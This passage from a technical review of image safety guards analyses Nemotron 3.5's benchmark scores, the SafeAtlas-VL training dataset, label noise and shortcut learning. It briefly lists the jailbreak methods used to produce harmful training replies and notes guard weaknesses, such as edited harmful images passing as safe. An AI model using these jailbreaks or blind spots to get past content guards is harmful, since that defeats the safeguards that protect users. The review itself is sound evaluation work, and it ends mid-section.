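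Publishing the data could also help attackers, who might use it to learn what the guard blocks and what it allows, or to train a model that disguises harmful content. Singh and colleagues released it anyway to support open research, and ask people to treat it as sensitive.

### Scores on harmful images

NVIDIA reports two tests of Nemotron 3.5 on harmful requests with images. On VLGuard, the guard's accuracy was 0.89 and its F1 was 0.90. On MM-SafetyBench, its accuracy was 0.55 and its F1 was 0.71.

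An F1 of 0.71 looks respectable beside an accuracy barely better than a coin toss, but the two numbers describe the same result. Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench from 5,040 pairs of images and questions that a model should decline to answer, so every item counts as harmful. A guard can't raise a false alarm on such a set, and its precision is therefore always 1. Accuracy equals recall, because the only way to be right is to flag the item. If r is the recall, then

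F1 = 2 × 1 × r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.71

The guard missed 45% of the items. Flagging everything would have given a perfect score on both measures.

The same confusion affects NVIDIA's headline figure for Nemotron 3. In its announcement, NVIDIA claims an average accuracy of 84% on multimodal tests, but the caption of the accompanying chart equates accuracy with F1. The model card gives accuracies of 85% on VLGuard, 56% on MM-SafetyBench and 76% on FigStep, a set of harmful instructions drawn as pictures of text. These average 72%.

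Some misses on MM-SafetyBench are not alarming. About 24% of the items ask for legal, financial or health advice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key phrases in these questions are typically not harmful. Another 18% concern political lobbying or government decisions. A guard that allowed all of these and caught everything else would score 58%, so a score of 55% could equally mean that the guard caught nearly all the requests about bombs and malware or that it missed almost half of them. Singh and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for category-level results, but its tables have none for this benchmark.

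VLGuard is a more informative test because it includes harmless items. Zong and colleagues paired each of 558 safe images with one safe and one unsafe instruction, and each of 442 harmful images with a single instruction. This gives 1,558 items, 1,000 of them harmful. If NVIDIA used the whole set, the rounded accuracy and F1 it reported imply that the guard missed between 15% and 18% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the harmless ones.

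Singh and colleagues also ran other models on both sets. The last column and last row of the table below are calculated, assuming the full sets were used.

| Model | VLGuard F1 | MM-SafetyBench F1 | MM-SafetyBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.35 | 0.48 | 32% |
| Flagging everything | 0.78 | 1.00 | 100% |

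VLGuard puts Meta's guards at a disadvantage because it counts a harmful image as unsafe even when the request is harmless. Meta's guards classify the request or the reply and use the image only as context. A guard that labelled all 442 harmful images safe but made no other mistakes would have an F1 of only 0.72.

As with ShieldGemma 2, the fairest comparison is with the original Gemma 3 4B. NVIDIA's training raised F1 by 0.15 on VLGuard and by 0.11 on MM-SafetyBench. These gains come from the whole mixture of photographs, documents, text and synthetic examples. Singh and colleagues did not train a version with generated images in place of the photographs, so their results can't show whether real images were the better choice.

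NVIDIA had published a weaker result for Nemotron 3 on RTVLM, another set of requests with images, where accuracy was 0.74 and F1 only 0.38. Those scores imply about 8 correct flags and 26 errors per 100 items. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3.5 has no RTVLM score, and Singh and colleagues used the set only to measure speed.

The tests also leave out much of what the guards are supposed to do. Neither VLGuard nor MM-SafetyBench includes replies for a guard to judge, so NVIDIA's published scores for judging replies come from text conversations. Singh and colleagues report no separate results for custom policies applied to images. NVIDIA has an internal test set of about 6,000 examples that might cover these tasks, but it hasn't published the scores.

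NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* page in its API documentation is the wrong source for that model's scores, because it repeats the results for Nemotron 3, including an F1 of 0.87 on VLGuard. The page also omits Wikimedia from the image sources.

### Scores on harmless documents

NVIDIA included the harmless documents and charts in the training data to stop the guard from blocking ordinary office work. To see how often it still does so, NVIDIA ran the guard on three public image-understanding benchmarks and assumed that every item was safe. DocVQA has questions about documents, AI2D about school diagrams, and MMMU about many academic subjects. The number of false alarms is calculated from the rates.

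| Test set | Items | Nemotron 3.5 false positives | False alarms | Llama Guard 4 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 5,188 | 6.0% | 311 | 1.5% |
| MMMU | 10,500 | 3.0% | 315 | 6.1% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The rates for Llama Guard 4 come from Singh and colleagues. Nemotron 3.5 flagged half as many MMMU items as Llama Guard 4 but four times as many documents. An insurance company that processed 10,000 harmless scans a day could expect Nemotron 3.5 to block about 600 of them and Llama Guard 4 about 150.

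This is surprising because the guard trained on harmless documents. Singh and colleagues suggest that documents can resemble privacy-sensitive content, which is one of the guard's unsafe categories. A form with a name, address and signature may look much the same whether its owner wants help filling it in or a thief wants to exploit it. To learn to tell these cases apart, a guard would need to train on similar forms with harmful requests as well as on harmless ones.

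Resolution may contribute too. The guard shrinks every image to 896 × 896 pixels, which leaves about 11 pixels of height for each line on an 80-line page. If small print becomes unreadable, the guard has to rely more on the general look of the page.

The newer guard, Nemotron 3.5, did not improve on this problem. NVIDIA measured slightly higher false positive rates for it than for Nemotron 3, which had rates of 5.8% on DocVQA and 2.3% on MMMU. Singh and colleagues call for more training data aimed at documents.

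## SafeAtlas-VL: seven image generators beside a large web collection

SafeAtlas-VL is a dataset for training vision guards, released in August 2026 by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents its mixture of web and generated images more fully than OpenAI, Meta, Google or NVIDIA have for their guards. The training set has 1,503,284 examples and 746,895 different images. That is about 24 times as many examples as Meta used for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

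The dataset covers all three classification tasks, with 228,727 examples for judging an image alone, 528,916 for judging a request with its image, and 745,641 for judging a reply.

### The raw pool

Wang and colleagues started with 238.2 million candidate images, of which 211.4 million came from the web.

| Source | Images (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News, social media, streaming and literary sites | 146.08 | 61.3% |
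| Search engines | 38.05 | 16.0% |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 27.27 | 11.4% |
| Image generators | 26.80 | 11.3% |

The SafeAtlas-VL paper describes the web images as real-world photographs but does not mention checking whether any were generated. A recent collection of this size almost certainly contains some, so generated images probably make up more than 11.3% of the pool.

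SafeAtlas-VL also dropped candidates flagged as showing minors, identifiable faces or visible watermarks, or as raising clear privacy or ownership concerns. This protects people, but it removes many news photographs of violence. A generated face usually isn't a real person's, so if the rule removed faces mainly from the web images, a clear face would become a sign that a picture was generated.

### 1.1 million prompts, about six generators each

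Many harmful scenes are too rare online to collect systematically, which is why Wang and colleagues added generated images. Their roughly 1.1 million prompts came from several places:

- They took prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) and T2ISafety, two benchmarks for the safety of image generators. The first has relatively few prompts, so OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote variants of them.
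- They sampled 500,000 general prompts from DiffusionDB, a public prompt collection. Qwen3.5 rewrote them into safety-sensitive versions with the same subject, setting and style.
- They added descriptions of scenes for each kind of harm in their taxonomy.

Wang and colleagues describe generating images only from the rewritten prompts. Using the original prompts as well could have paired each risky picture with a harmless one.

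The seven generators were Ideogram, FLUX, DALL·E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Each time they assigned a prompt to a generator, they made four pictures from different seeds, the random numbers from which a generator starts. The totals show how many generators a typical prompt went to:

26.8 million pictures / 4 seeds = 6.7 million assignments

6.7 million assignments / 1.1 million prompts ≈ 6.1 generators per prompt

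Sending every prompt to all seven generators would have produced 30.8 million pictures, 4.4 million from each. The pool contains 4 million fewer than that total, possibly because DALL·E 3, which has its own safety filters, refused many of the prompts. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of pictures from each generator, so one or two of the seven may have contributed very little.

### Does using several generators help?

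Wang and colleagues used seven generators to keep the style and artifacts of any one from dominating. They did not test whether this worked, but studies outside safety suggest that it can.

In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) trained models similar to CLIP on 500,000 generated images, taken from one generator or from several. Using four generators instead of one, with the same number of images, raised the overall score by 6.2%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that match images with text. Simple classifiers built on the models' image features did slightly worse, which Brusini and colleagues attribute to the loss of texture shortcuts. Their single generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four, so some of the gain may come from better images from the newer ones.

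*NutriMLLM* (2026), a study of models that estimate nutrients from pictures of food, found a similar benefit. On an independent set of real photographs, models trained on images from two generators had an average error of around 100%, compared with 109–110% for models trained on images from either generator alone. If the combined set was also larger, its size may explain part of the improvement.

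Mixing generators can't remove traces they all share. *Community Forensics* (2024) trained detectors of fake images on increasing numbers of latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. The detectors improved on every type of generator tested, including types outside that family. This suggests that very different generators share some traces, and a guard could learn those too.

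A classifier that learns such traces can misclassify images. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026), a classifier learned its older classes from generated images and its newest classes from real ones. It then assigned real images of the older classes to the newest classes, because it had learned only the newest classes from real images.

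Wang and colleagues labelled the web and generated images in SafeAtlas-VL by the same procedure, and an image's source did not determine its label. But most of the prompts were meant to produce risky scenes, so generated images may still be harmful more often than web images. The proportion of harmful images within each source has not been published.

### Filtering down to 746,895 images

Wang and colleagues removed exact duplicates, blurred images, and images that were too large, small, bright or dark. They then looked for near duplicates by comparing the images' CLIP embeddings. They linked images with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, and kept the best-quality image from each linked group.

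The last filter selected images related to safety. For each of the 55 subcategories in the taxonomy's 15 harm categories, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions, such as "An image of shoplifting in stores". This gave more than 8,480 texts. CLIP compared every image with every text, and an image stayed in the pool only if its best match scored above 0.3.

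CLIP compares the picture itself, unlike Google's caption filter for ShieldGemma 2, so a photograph of a fatal crash could pass even if its caption is vague. Harmless lookalikes, such as raspberry jam on white tiles, might also pass.

The method is weaker for harms with no distinctive look. The description "An image of illegal trade agreements" probably matches any photograph of people signing papers. This may partly explain why 68% of the individually labeled images were rated at the safest level, even though every image had matched a text about harm.

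The taxonomy also has no category or subcategory for sexual content or self-harm, which is surprising for an image guard. One scene description, "An image of explicit nudity", is listed under sexism. Gambling, multi-level marketing and lending do have subcategories, and seven of the eight sample texts for lending mention PayPal.

After labelling, Wang and colleagues sampled the remaining pool by task, safety level and harm category. The training set contains about one in 319 of the original candidates.

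### The missing share of generated images

The 11.3% figure applies only to the raw pool. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports what share of the 746,895 training images was generated.

The filters could have raised or lowered the share of generated images. Four pictures made from the same prompt by the same generator often look alike, so removing near duplicates may have cut proportionally more generated images than real ones. The relevance filter probably favoured generated images, because some of the scene descriptions served both as prompts for the generators and as texts for the filter. A picture generated from "An image of shoplifting in stores" is more likely to pass when CLIP compares it with the same words. The pool had 36 times as many generated images as the final set needed, so supply did not limit their share.

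Wang and colleagues recorded which generator made each picture, so they should be able to count the images from each one. Outsiders can't easily do so because the public fields, according to the dataset card for *SafeAtlas-VL*, include the image, its labels and any request or reply, but not the image's source. The public training set is also incomplete, with 1,000,000 examples and 594,487 images, and researchers have to fill in a form to get access.

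### Two GPT models label the images

For image classification, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assigned a safety level and a harm category. Wang and colleagues kept only the images on which the two models agreed. Qwen3.5 only repaired badly formatted answers and invalid categories.

Labels can depend heavily on the model that assigns them. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three existing image safety checkers agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of 400 generated images. Requiring two models to agree should catch some errors, but it also removes many borderline images.

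Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are easy and 100 are hard, and each model correctly labels 98% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones as safe or unsafe. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent.

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement rule | 900 | 100 |
| Kept because both models agree | 865 | 52 |
| Kept with the wrong label | Fewer than 1 | 16 |

The rule halves the number of hard images, and 31% of those that remain have the wrong label. If the two models made exactly the same mistakes, the rule would keep all 100 hard images, and 40 of them would have the wrong label.

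Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. So did models from the same company, like GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, but only by a few percentage points. These were text questions, so the figures may not apply to images.

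Wang and colleagues do not report how many images they discarded because labelling models disagreed, but their own experiments suggest that disputed examples are useful for training. Guards trained only on the safest and most unsafe of their five levels had an average F1 of about 68% on outside tests. Including the three middle levels, which contain many requests and replies on which the labelling models disagreed, raised it to about 78%. The amount of training data also changed, so the disputed examples may not account for the whole gain.

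### Three older guards label requests and replies

Vision-language models wrote the requests and replies. For each image, one randomly chosen model wrote four requests, two of them under jailbreak instructions. Each request got four replies: one under strict safety instructions, one without special instructions and two under jailbreaks. An image could have up to 16 conversations, though the final set has only about one labelled reply per image. A different model checked each item for relevance.

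Unlike Meta, Wang and colleagues say which jailbreaks they used. They gave the model an unrestricted persona, set the task in fiction, demanded compliance, or expressed the harmful intent indirectly. Varying the method should make it harder for a guard to recognise harmful replies by the traces of one jailbreak.

Three existing guards then labelled every request and reply. Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL, an open guard that writes out its reasoning, used the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard could also use "controversial". Wang and colleagues sorted the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of labels into five levels.

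They ordered the combinations by running the guards on two existing datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and calculating how often each combination occurred with material that those datasets labelled unsafe. Unanimous verdicts became the two "core" levels, and the other ten combinations formed the levels in between.

| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
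| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The rates rise steadily, which supports the order. But the request column is puzzling, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere list both datasets as containing only unsafe requests. They do not explain which requests counted as safe here.

Even unanimous verdicts are sometimes wrong. If 6.6% of the 141,730 "safe core" replies in SafeAtlas-VL were also unsafe, guards trained on the dataset would learn to pass more than 9,000 harmful replies.

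More labelling models might not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides, using the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with φ = 0.391 provided about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority view of 100 people 90.9% of the time, while independent models would almost never have been wrong. Three guards with the same correlation would provide about 1.7 votes. Kohli tested general-purpose models on text, and the three guards disagree often, so their errors may be less correlated.

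The five levels also mean different things in different parts of the dataset. A request is labeled "boundary uncertain" when the older guards disagreed about it, while an image gets that label when both GPT models agreed on it.

### What the new guards inherit

Wang and colleagues used these labels to train three guards, called SafeAtlas Guard, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The guards can inherit the weaknesses of the models that labelled their data.

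Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it can't detect the harm in "Where can I get one of these?" when the question accompanies a photograph of a hand grenade. If it classifies the request as "safe", the request can't reach "unsafe core", even if both of the other guards flag it. The request is then labeled "disputed" because Qwen3Guard doesn't receive the image, not because there is real doubt about the harm.

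Llama Guard 4 missed 59% of harmful replies to single images on Meta's own test, so some replies in SafeAtlas-VL are probably "disputed" only because Llama Guard 4 missed the harm. Meta also trained it on its own older data, part of which Llama 3.1 405B had labelled. Errors by Llama 3.1 405B could therefore have passed through Llama Guard 4 into SafeAtlas-VL without anyone checking the original labels.

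The guards also learned different policies. Meta's categories do not include gambling, for example, while SafeAtlas-VL has 25,475 replies in its gambling subcategory. When Llama Guard 4 labels one of these replies safe, it may be applying its own policy correctly.

Combining three guards limits the influence of each one. In outside tests, the 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas Guard scored higher on average than either of the guards that had labelled images with text. Wang and colleagues also kept the three original verdicts and trained the new guards to predict them. According to the model card for *SafeAtlas Guard 4B*, the guard returns these three predictions with its own answer for requests and replies. An operator can use them to see where the older guards would probably have disagreed.

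Other researchers also use guards as labellers. *No Safe Dose* (2026) labelled widely used image datasets with LlavaGuard, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and notes that its "unsafe" rates come from automated classifiers.

### What people checked

People reviewed 100 images from each of the 15 harm categories, with one request and one reply per image, and judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct. They checked whether the items fitted the harm category and each other, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the five safety levels. The review took place before the final round of construction, and Wang and colleagues used it to improve their prompts and instructions.

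Two other studies tested the levels directly. In one, three annotators compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one. They chose the item with the higher label 80.2% of the time when the labels were two or more levels apart, and 61.8% of the time when they were one level apart. Each annotator had a separate set of 500 pairs, so the study does not show how often they agreed with one another.

In the other study, five people assigned levels to 600 items, and the most common answer for each item became the reference. The last column gives the 8-billion-parameter guard's predictions.

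| Agreement with people | Original labels | Guard's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Same or neighbouring level | 83.8% | 91.7% |

Nearly half of the original labels differed from the human choice, though usually by only one level. The guard's ratings matched the human choice more often than its training labels did. This can happen when label errors are partly random, because training on many examples averages out some of the errors.

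The training method may have helped. Wang and colleagues spread each label over nearby levels, so that a "boundary uncertain" example counted as about 53% that level, 22% each of the two beside it and 1.5% each of the two extremes. Training therefore pushed the guard less strongly to reproduce a label that was off by one level. Averaging can't correct errors that all the labelling models share, such as missing a harm that none of them recognises.

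### Training on part of the data

Wang and colleagues also trained guards on fractions of the dataset. The average F1 rose with every larger fraction for all three model sizes, but going from half the data to all of it added little. About 750,000 examples would apparently have given most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the effect of the generated images. They did not compare guards trained on web images alone, on generated images alone and on both, and they did not vary the number of generators. SafeAtlas Guard's scores therefore can't show whether the 26.8 million generated candidates were worth making.

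Evidence from ordinary image recognition gives some reason for doubt. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real images retrieved for a task were better training data than generated ones. The paper investigated why by adding generator artifacts to real images. Any amount of artifacts lowered accuracy in telling aircraft models apart, while only strong artifacts had a significant effect on recognizing broad categories. Generated images also left out or distorted important details, such as the arrangement of an aircraft's engines. A guard that must tell a toy gun from a real one depends on similarly small details. But the comparison depends on suitable real images existing, and Wang and colleagues used generators for scenes they could rarely find.

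## Paired images that differ only in the harmful detail

A guard trained on a mixture like SafeAtlas-VL could learn to recognise the traces of image generators instead of harm. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In one example, a classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so knowing the hospital was often enough to guess the diagnosis.

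One remedy is to train on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite labels.

### A small dataset with three solutions

Imagine a training set of four pictures:

| Picture | Source | Light | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber points a knife at a shopkeeper | Generator | Dark | Unsafe |
| A man holds a knife to a hostage's throat | Generator | Dark | Unsafe |
| A cook slices onions | Camera | Bright | Safe |
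| A florist trims stems with a knife | Camera | Bright | Safe |

Any one of three rules would sort these pictures perfectly: a picture is unsafe if it shows someone threatening a person with a knife, if it is generated, or if it is dark. Nothing in the data favours the first rule. Testing on more pictures from the same two sources would not expose the problem, because all three rules would sort those correctly too. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with pictures of stars and moons, where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. A network trained on them learned the corners instead of the shapes, and could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

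The developer can then add an edited copy of each dark picture, with a mobile phone in place of the knife, and label both copies safe. The rules about darkness and generators now get only four of the six pictures right, but the rule about threats and the rule "a knife in the dark" both get all six right. To exclude the knife rule, the developer needs a counterpart that keeps the knife and removes the threat, such as a stallholder cutting fruit at a night market.

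Shortcuts in actual datasets can be harder to spot. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers meant to tell generated images from real ones. In the training data, the real images were compressed JPEG files and the generated ones were uncompressed. One classifier recognised 80% of uncompressed real photographs as real, but 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The photographs were real at every compression level, so the classifier had partly learned to detect JPEG compression. A guard could learn the same shortcut if most of its harmful training images came straight from a generator.

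Classifiers can also use the subject of a picture as a shortcut. Most sexual images collected online show women, and Lee (2025) describes how classifiers trained on them can flag a picture as harmful because it shows a woman, even when she is doing something ordinary.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found shortcuts in all five public safety datasets they checked. On VLGuard, one of NVIDIA's test sets, a simple classifier that used only colour statistics reached an AUC of 98.9%. The classifier must have been separating harmful pictures from safe ones, not harmful requests from safe ones, because more than half of the pictures come with both kinds of request. VLGuard's pictures come from older collections, which may differ in colour and layout.

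### Hateful Memes and its harmless counterparts

For harmful images, the remedy goes back to Hateful Memes, a set of 10,000 memes from Facebook's AI researchers. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a mild example. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a picture of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, and so does changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a minimal change to the picture that would make it harmless, and a minimal change to the caption that would do the same.

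A classifier that uses only captions must give the skunk and roses memes the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that uses only images likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong, because they share a picture.

This limits the accuracy of such classifiers, but they can still do better than guessing. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when picture and caption are combined, 20% are made harmless by a new picture, and 20% are made harmless by a new caption. If each harmless counterpart has its own hateful original in the test set, a classifier that reads only captions could reach 80% accuracy but no more.

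The actual scores in 2020 were lower. The caption-only model was right 62.8% of the time and the picture-only models about 52–53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model that used both reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. Developers still use the set, and *SingGuard* (2026) includes it among its image tests.

Counterparts can introduce their own shortcuts. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) notes that replacing their captions with simple descriptions of the picture made most of the hateful memes harmless. A classifier could learn that descriptive captions are safe, and so again rely on the caption alone.

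Zhang and colleagues paired harmless and harmful requests with identical photographs and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal numbers of a frozen model, to tell them apart. The probe reached an AUC of 96% even when a plain grey square replaced the photograph, because the wording of the requests was enough to distinguish them. They then built groups of four examples by combining two pictures with two requests. For example, one group combines pictures of fresh and spoiled food with requests to describe the food or help serve it. Only the request to help serve the spoiled food is unsafe, and a rule based on the picture alone or the request alone can't rank the unsafe example first in more than half of the groups. Probes that used both ranked it first in 96% of groups for one model and 93% for another.

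Text guards use the same remedy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training on harmful and harmless texts that share sensitive words, such as "chlorine gas", so that the words alone don't determine the label.

### How SafetyPairs edits a picture

Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each final meme in Hateful Memes, or about 4,500 hours for the whole set. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) automated the process for pictures that a guard judges on their own. Google's borderline pictures for ShieldGemma 2 are also meant to be difficult, but they don't come in pairs.

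Helbling and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Apple, started with harmful images from the training and test data of the image guard LlavaGuard. Each image comes with a policy and a written reason why it breaks that policy. The pipeline has five steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the image, paying attention to anything the policy covers.
2. GPT-4o writes an instruction of fewer than 15 words for the smallest change that would make the image acceptable. It also writes about five yes-or-no questions about the result.
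3. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editing model, carries out the instruction four times from different seeds.
4. GPT-4o answers the questions for each edited image, and one wrong answer is enough to reject it. If all four images fail, the pipeline tries again with a new instruction, up to three times in total.
5. The researchers check the images that remain.

Some questions test whether the intended change happened, and others test whether everything else stayed the same. In one case, the check rejected an edit that had needlessly altered a flag. None of the questions is about whether the picture is safe, because vision-language models are unreliable at judging safety.

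GPT-4o rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, leaving about 22% of the original edits. The final set has 1,510 pairs in nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters.

These checks do not guarantee that the new label is correct. In one worked example given to GPT-4o, a masked attacker corners a terrified man with a knife, and the suggested edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat. The questions cover only whether the attacker holds a knife or a bat, so the edited picture would pass even though it still shows people engaging in violence, which the policy prohibits. Helbling and colleagues describe their own check as a comparison with the edit instruction. If they did not also compare each picture with the policy, some of the "safe" images may be unsafe.

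### How models scored on the pairs

Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models one picture at a time, together with the policy. None of the models had extra training for the task. The table shows five of the models. Its last column follows from the other two because half of the images in each set are harmful.

| Model (LlavaGuard / SafetyPairs, %) | Accuracy | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
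|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3 / 73.0 | 69.9 / 64.2 | 19 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72.9 / 69.9 | 67.4 / 61.7 | 22 / 22 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 / 63.1 | 46.2 / 39.2 | 10 / 13 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.3 / 67.1 | 51.2 / 43.6 | 17 / 9 |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5 / 57.9 | 31.6 / 20.9 | 7 / 5 |

All eight models did worse on SafetyPairs. Helbling and colleagues report a drop of about five points in accuracy and F1, but the drops in their published scores average 3.3 points for accuracy and 4.3 for F1. When a model failed on a pair, it most often classified both images as safe.

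They suggest that the models' image encoders struggle to tell such similar pictures apart. The last column doesn't fit this explanation well. If near-copies of harmful pictures confused the models, false alarms on the edited pictures should have risen, but they rose clearly only for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the drop comes from missed harmful images, which are unedited LlavaGuard originals. The models judged each picture separately, so having an edited counterpart elsewhere in the set can't have made an original harder to classify.

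The selection of originals is a more likely cause. Edits probably succeed most often when the harm lies in one small object, which is also easy to overlook. Helbling and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 made more errors on pairs that its image encoder represented more similarly, which fits both explanations.

### Training guards on pairs

Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs to train small guards, which were probes on four frozen image encoders, much like OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 3. For each harm category, they trained a probe on 2 to 32 LlavaGuard images per class, with or without edited safe versions of the harmful images, and tested it on held-out LlavaGuard images.

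The probes trained with edited images had higher F1 and AUC. Helbling and colleagues plot the gains but do not state their size. Adding one edit of each harmful image also enlarges the training set, from 64 images to 96 when there are 32 per class. They do not report a comparison with 32 extra ordinary safe images, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the pairing. The results are also weak evidence about guards trained on hundreds of thousands of images, where a shortcut is less likely to arise by chance.

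In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a larger guard, based on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. They used Google's Nano Banana to edit harmful images from LlavaGuard's training set, and tested the guard under five policies on 62 pairs made the same way.

| Model | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B without guard training | 48.7 |
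| Trained on the original LlavaGuard images | 45.6 |
| Trained on the set with edited images | 49.4 |

Training on the original images made the model worse, and the edited images brought it slightly above its starting point. More than half of the 3.8-point gain from the edited images came from the most permissive policy, under which every test image is safe and a guard can improve just by flagging fewer images. With only 62 pairs, the differences under the other policies could easily be due to chance.

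### Traces of the editor

In both datasets, the editor only turned harmful pictures into harmless ones. Helbling and colleagues chose this direction because the results looked more realistic, and it also avoided creating new harmful images. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* explains that Piao and colleagues had wanted to edit in both directions, but Nano Banana does not allow explicit harmful content.

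The harmful picture in each of these pairs is an edited copy of the safe one, so a classifier can learn to detect traces of editing instead of the harmful detail. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that these traces can cover the whole picture. Many editing models compress and reconstruct the entire image, which slightly changes even the areas that should stay the same. When Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%.

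A guard that learned this shortcut would tend to pass any harmful picture that someone had edited. OpenAI avoided a similar problem with DALL·E 3 by pasting patches into both racy and non-racy examples. Similarly, developers could edit the harmful pictures too without changing their label, for instance by giving the attacker a different shirt. Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area would also help. Helbling and colleagues don't describe taking either step, nor do Piao and colleagues.

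The shortcut "edited means safe" probably doesn't explain the gains in the SafetyPairs experiment. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that probes on frozen image encoders almost never detect the traces of reconstruction. Helbling and colleagues also tested on unedited images, where the shortcut doesn't help. The risk is greater when a developer also trains the image encoder, because the encoder can then learn to detect the traces.

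### A pair marks one policy's line

Each pair starts from a harmful image that someone had to find, so the method does not relieve the shortage of such images. Helbling and colleagues say their main bottleneck is the supply of harmful images with written reasons.

The pair's labels also depend on the policy. Piao and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs under each of their five policies. The share of pictures labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a kiss. Only half of the pictures are unedited originals, so at least 11 of the edited "safe" pictures must violate the strictest policy.

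A developer who changes the policy has to check both labels again and may also need a different edit. Suppose an editor has replaced a revolver in a museum case with a camera. The pair is useful under a policy that bans all images of guns, but both pictures are safe under a policy that allows historical weapons. The developer would then need an edit that keeps the revolver and changes how someone is using it.

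## Text drawn into images and harm from combinations

Words can make a picture harmful without changing the scene, and a guard has to handle three different cases.

| Case | Picture | Typed request | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside the picture | A sticky note with the question "How can I read my sister's messages without her knowing?" | "Please answer this" | The words on the note |
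| Caption that changes the meaning | A boy eating lunch at school, above the caption "Feeding time at the zoo" | None | The caption applied to the boy |
| Harmless picture with a harmless request | A blank sick-note form from a doctor's surgery | "Fill this in for me with Monday's date" | The forged note that would result |

A system could handle the sticky note by transcribing it and passing the words to a text guard, which would treat them like a typed question. Transcription isn't enough for the school photograph, because "Feeding time at the zoo" would be harmless under a picture of a giraffe. The guard has to read the caption and also recognize that it refers to a child, much as it would with the memes in Hateful Memes. With the sick note, neither the note nor the request shows the harm on its own, and the same request would be fine with a gym membership form.

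NVIDIA gives two examples of harm from combining an image with text. In the better one, a picture of a swastika with text about a celebration may be acceptable in India, where the swastika is a traditional religious symbol, but the same picture and text in German could amount to incitement. In the other, a photograph of a kitchen knife is safe with a remark about cooking and a violation with a statement that the user will harm someone with it. This example is weaker because a text guard would flag that statement without the photograph.

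### What the training data need

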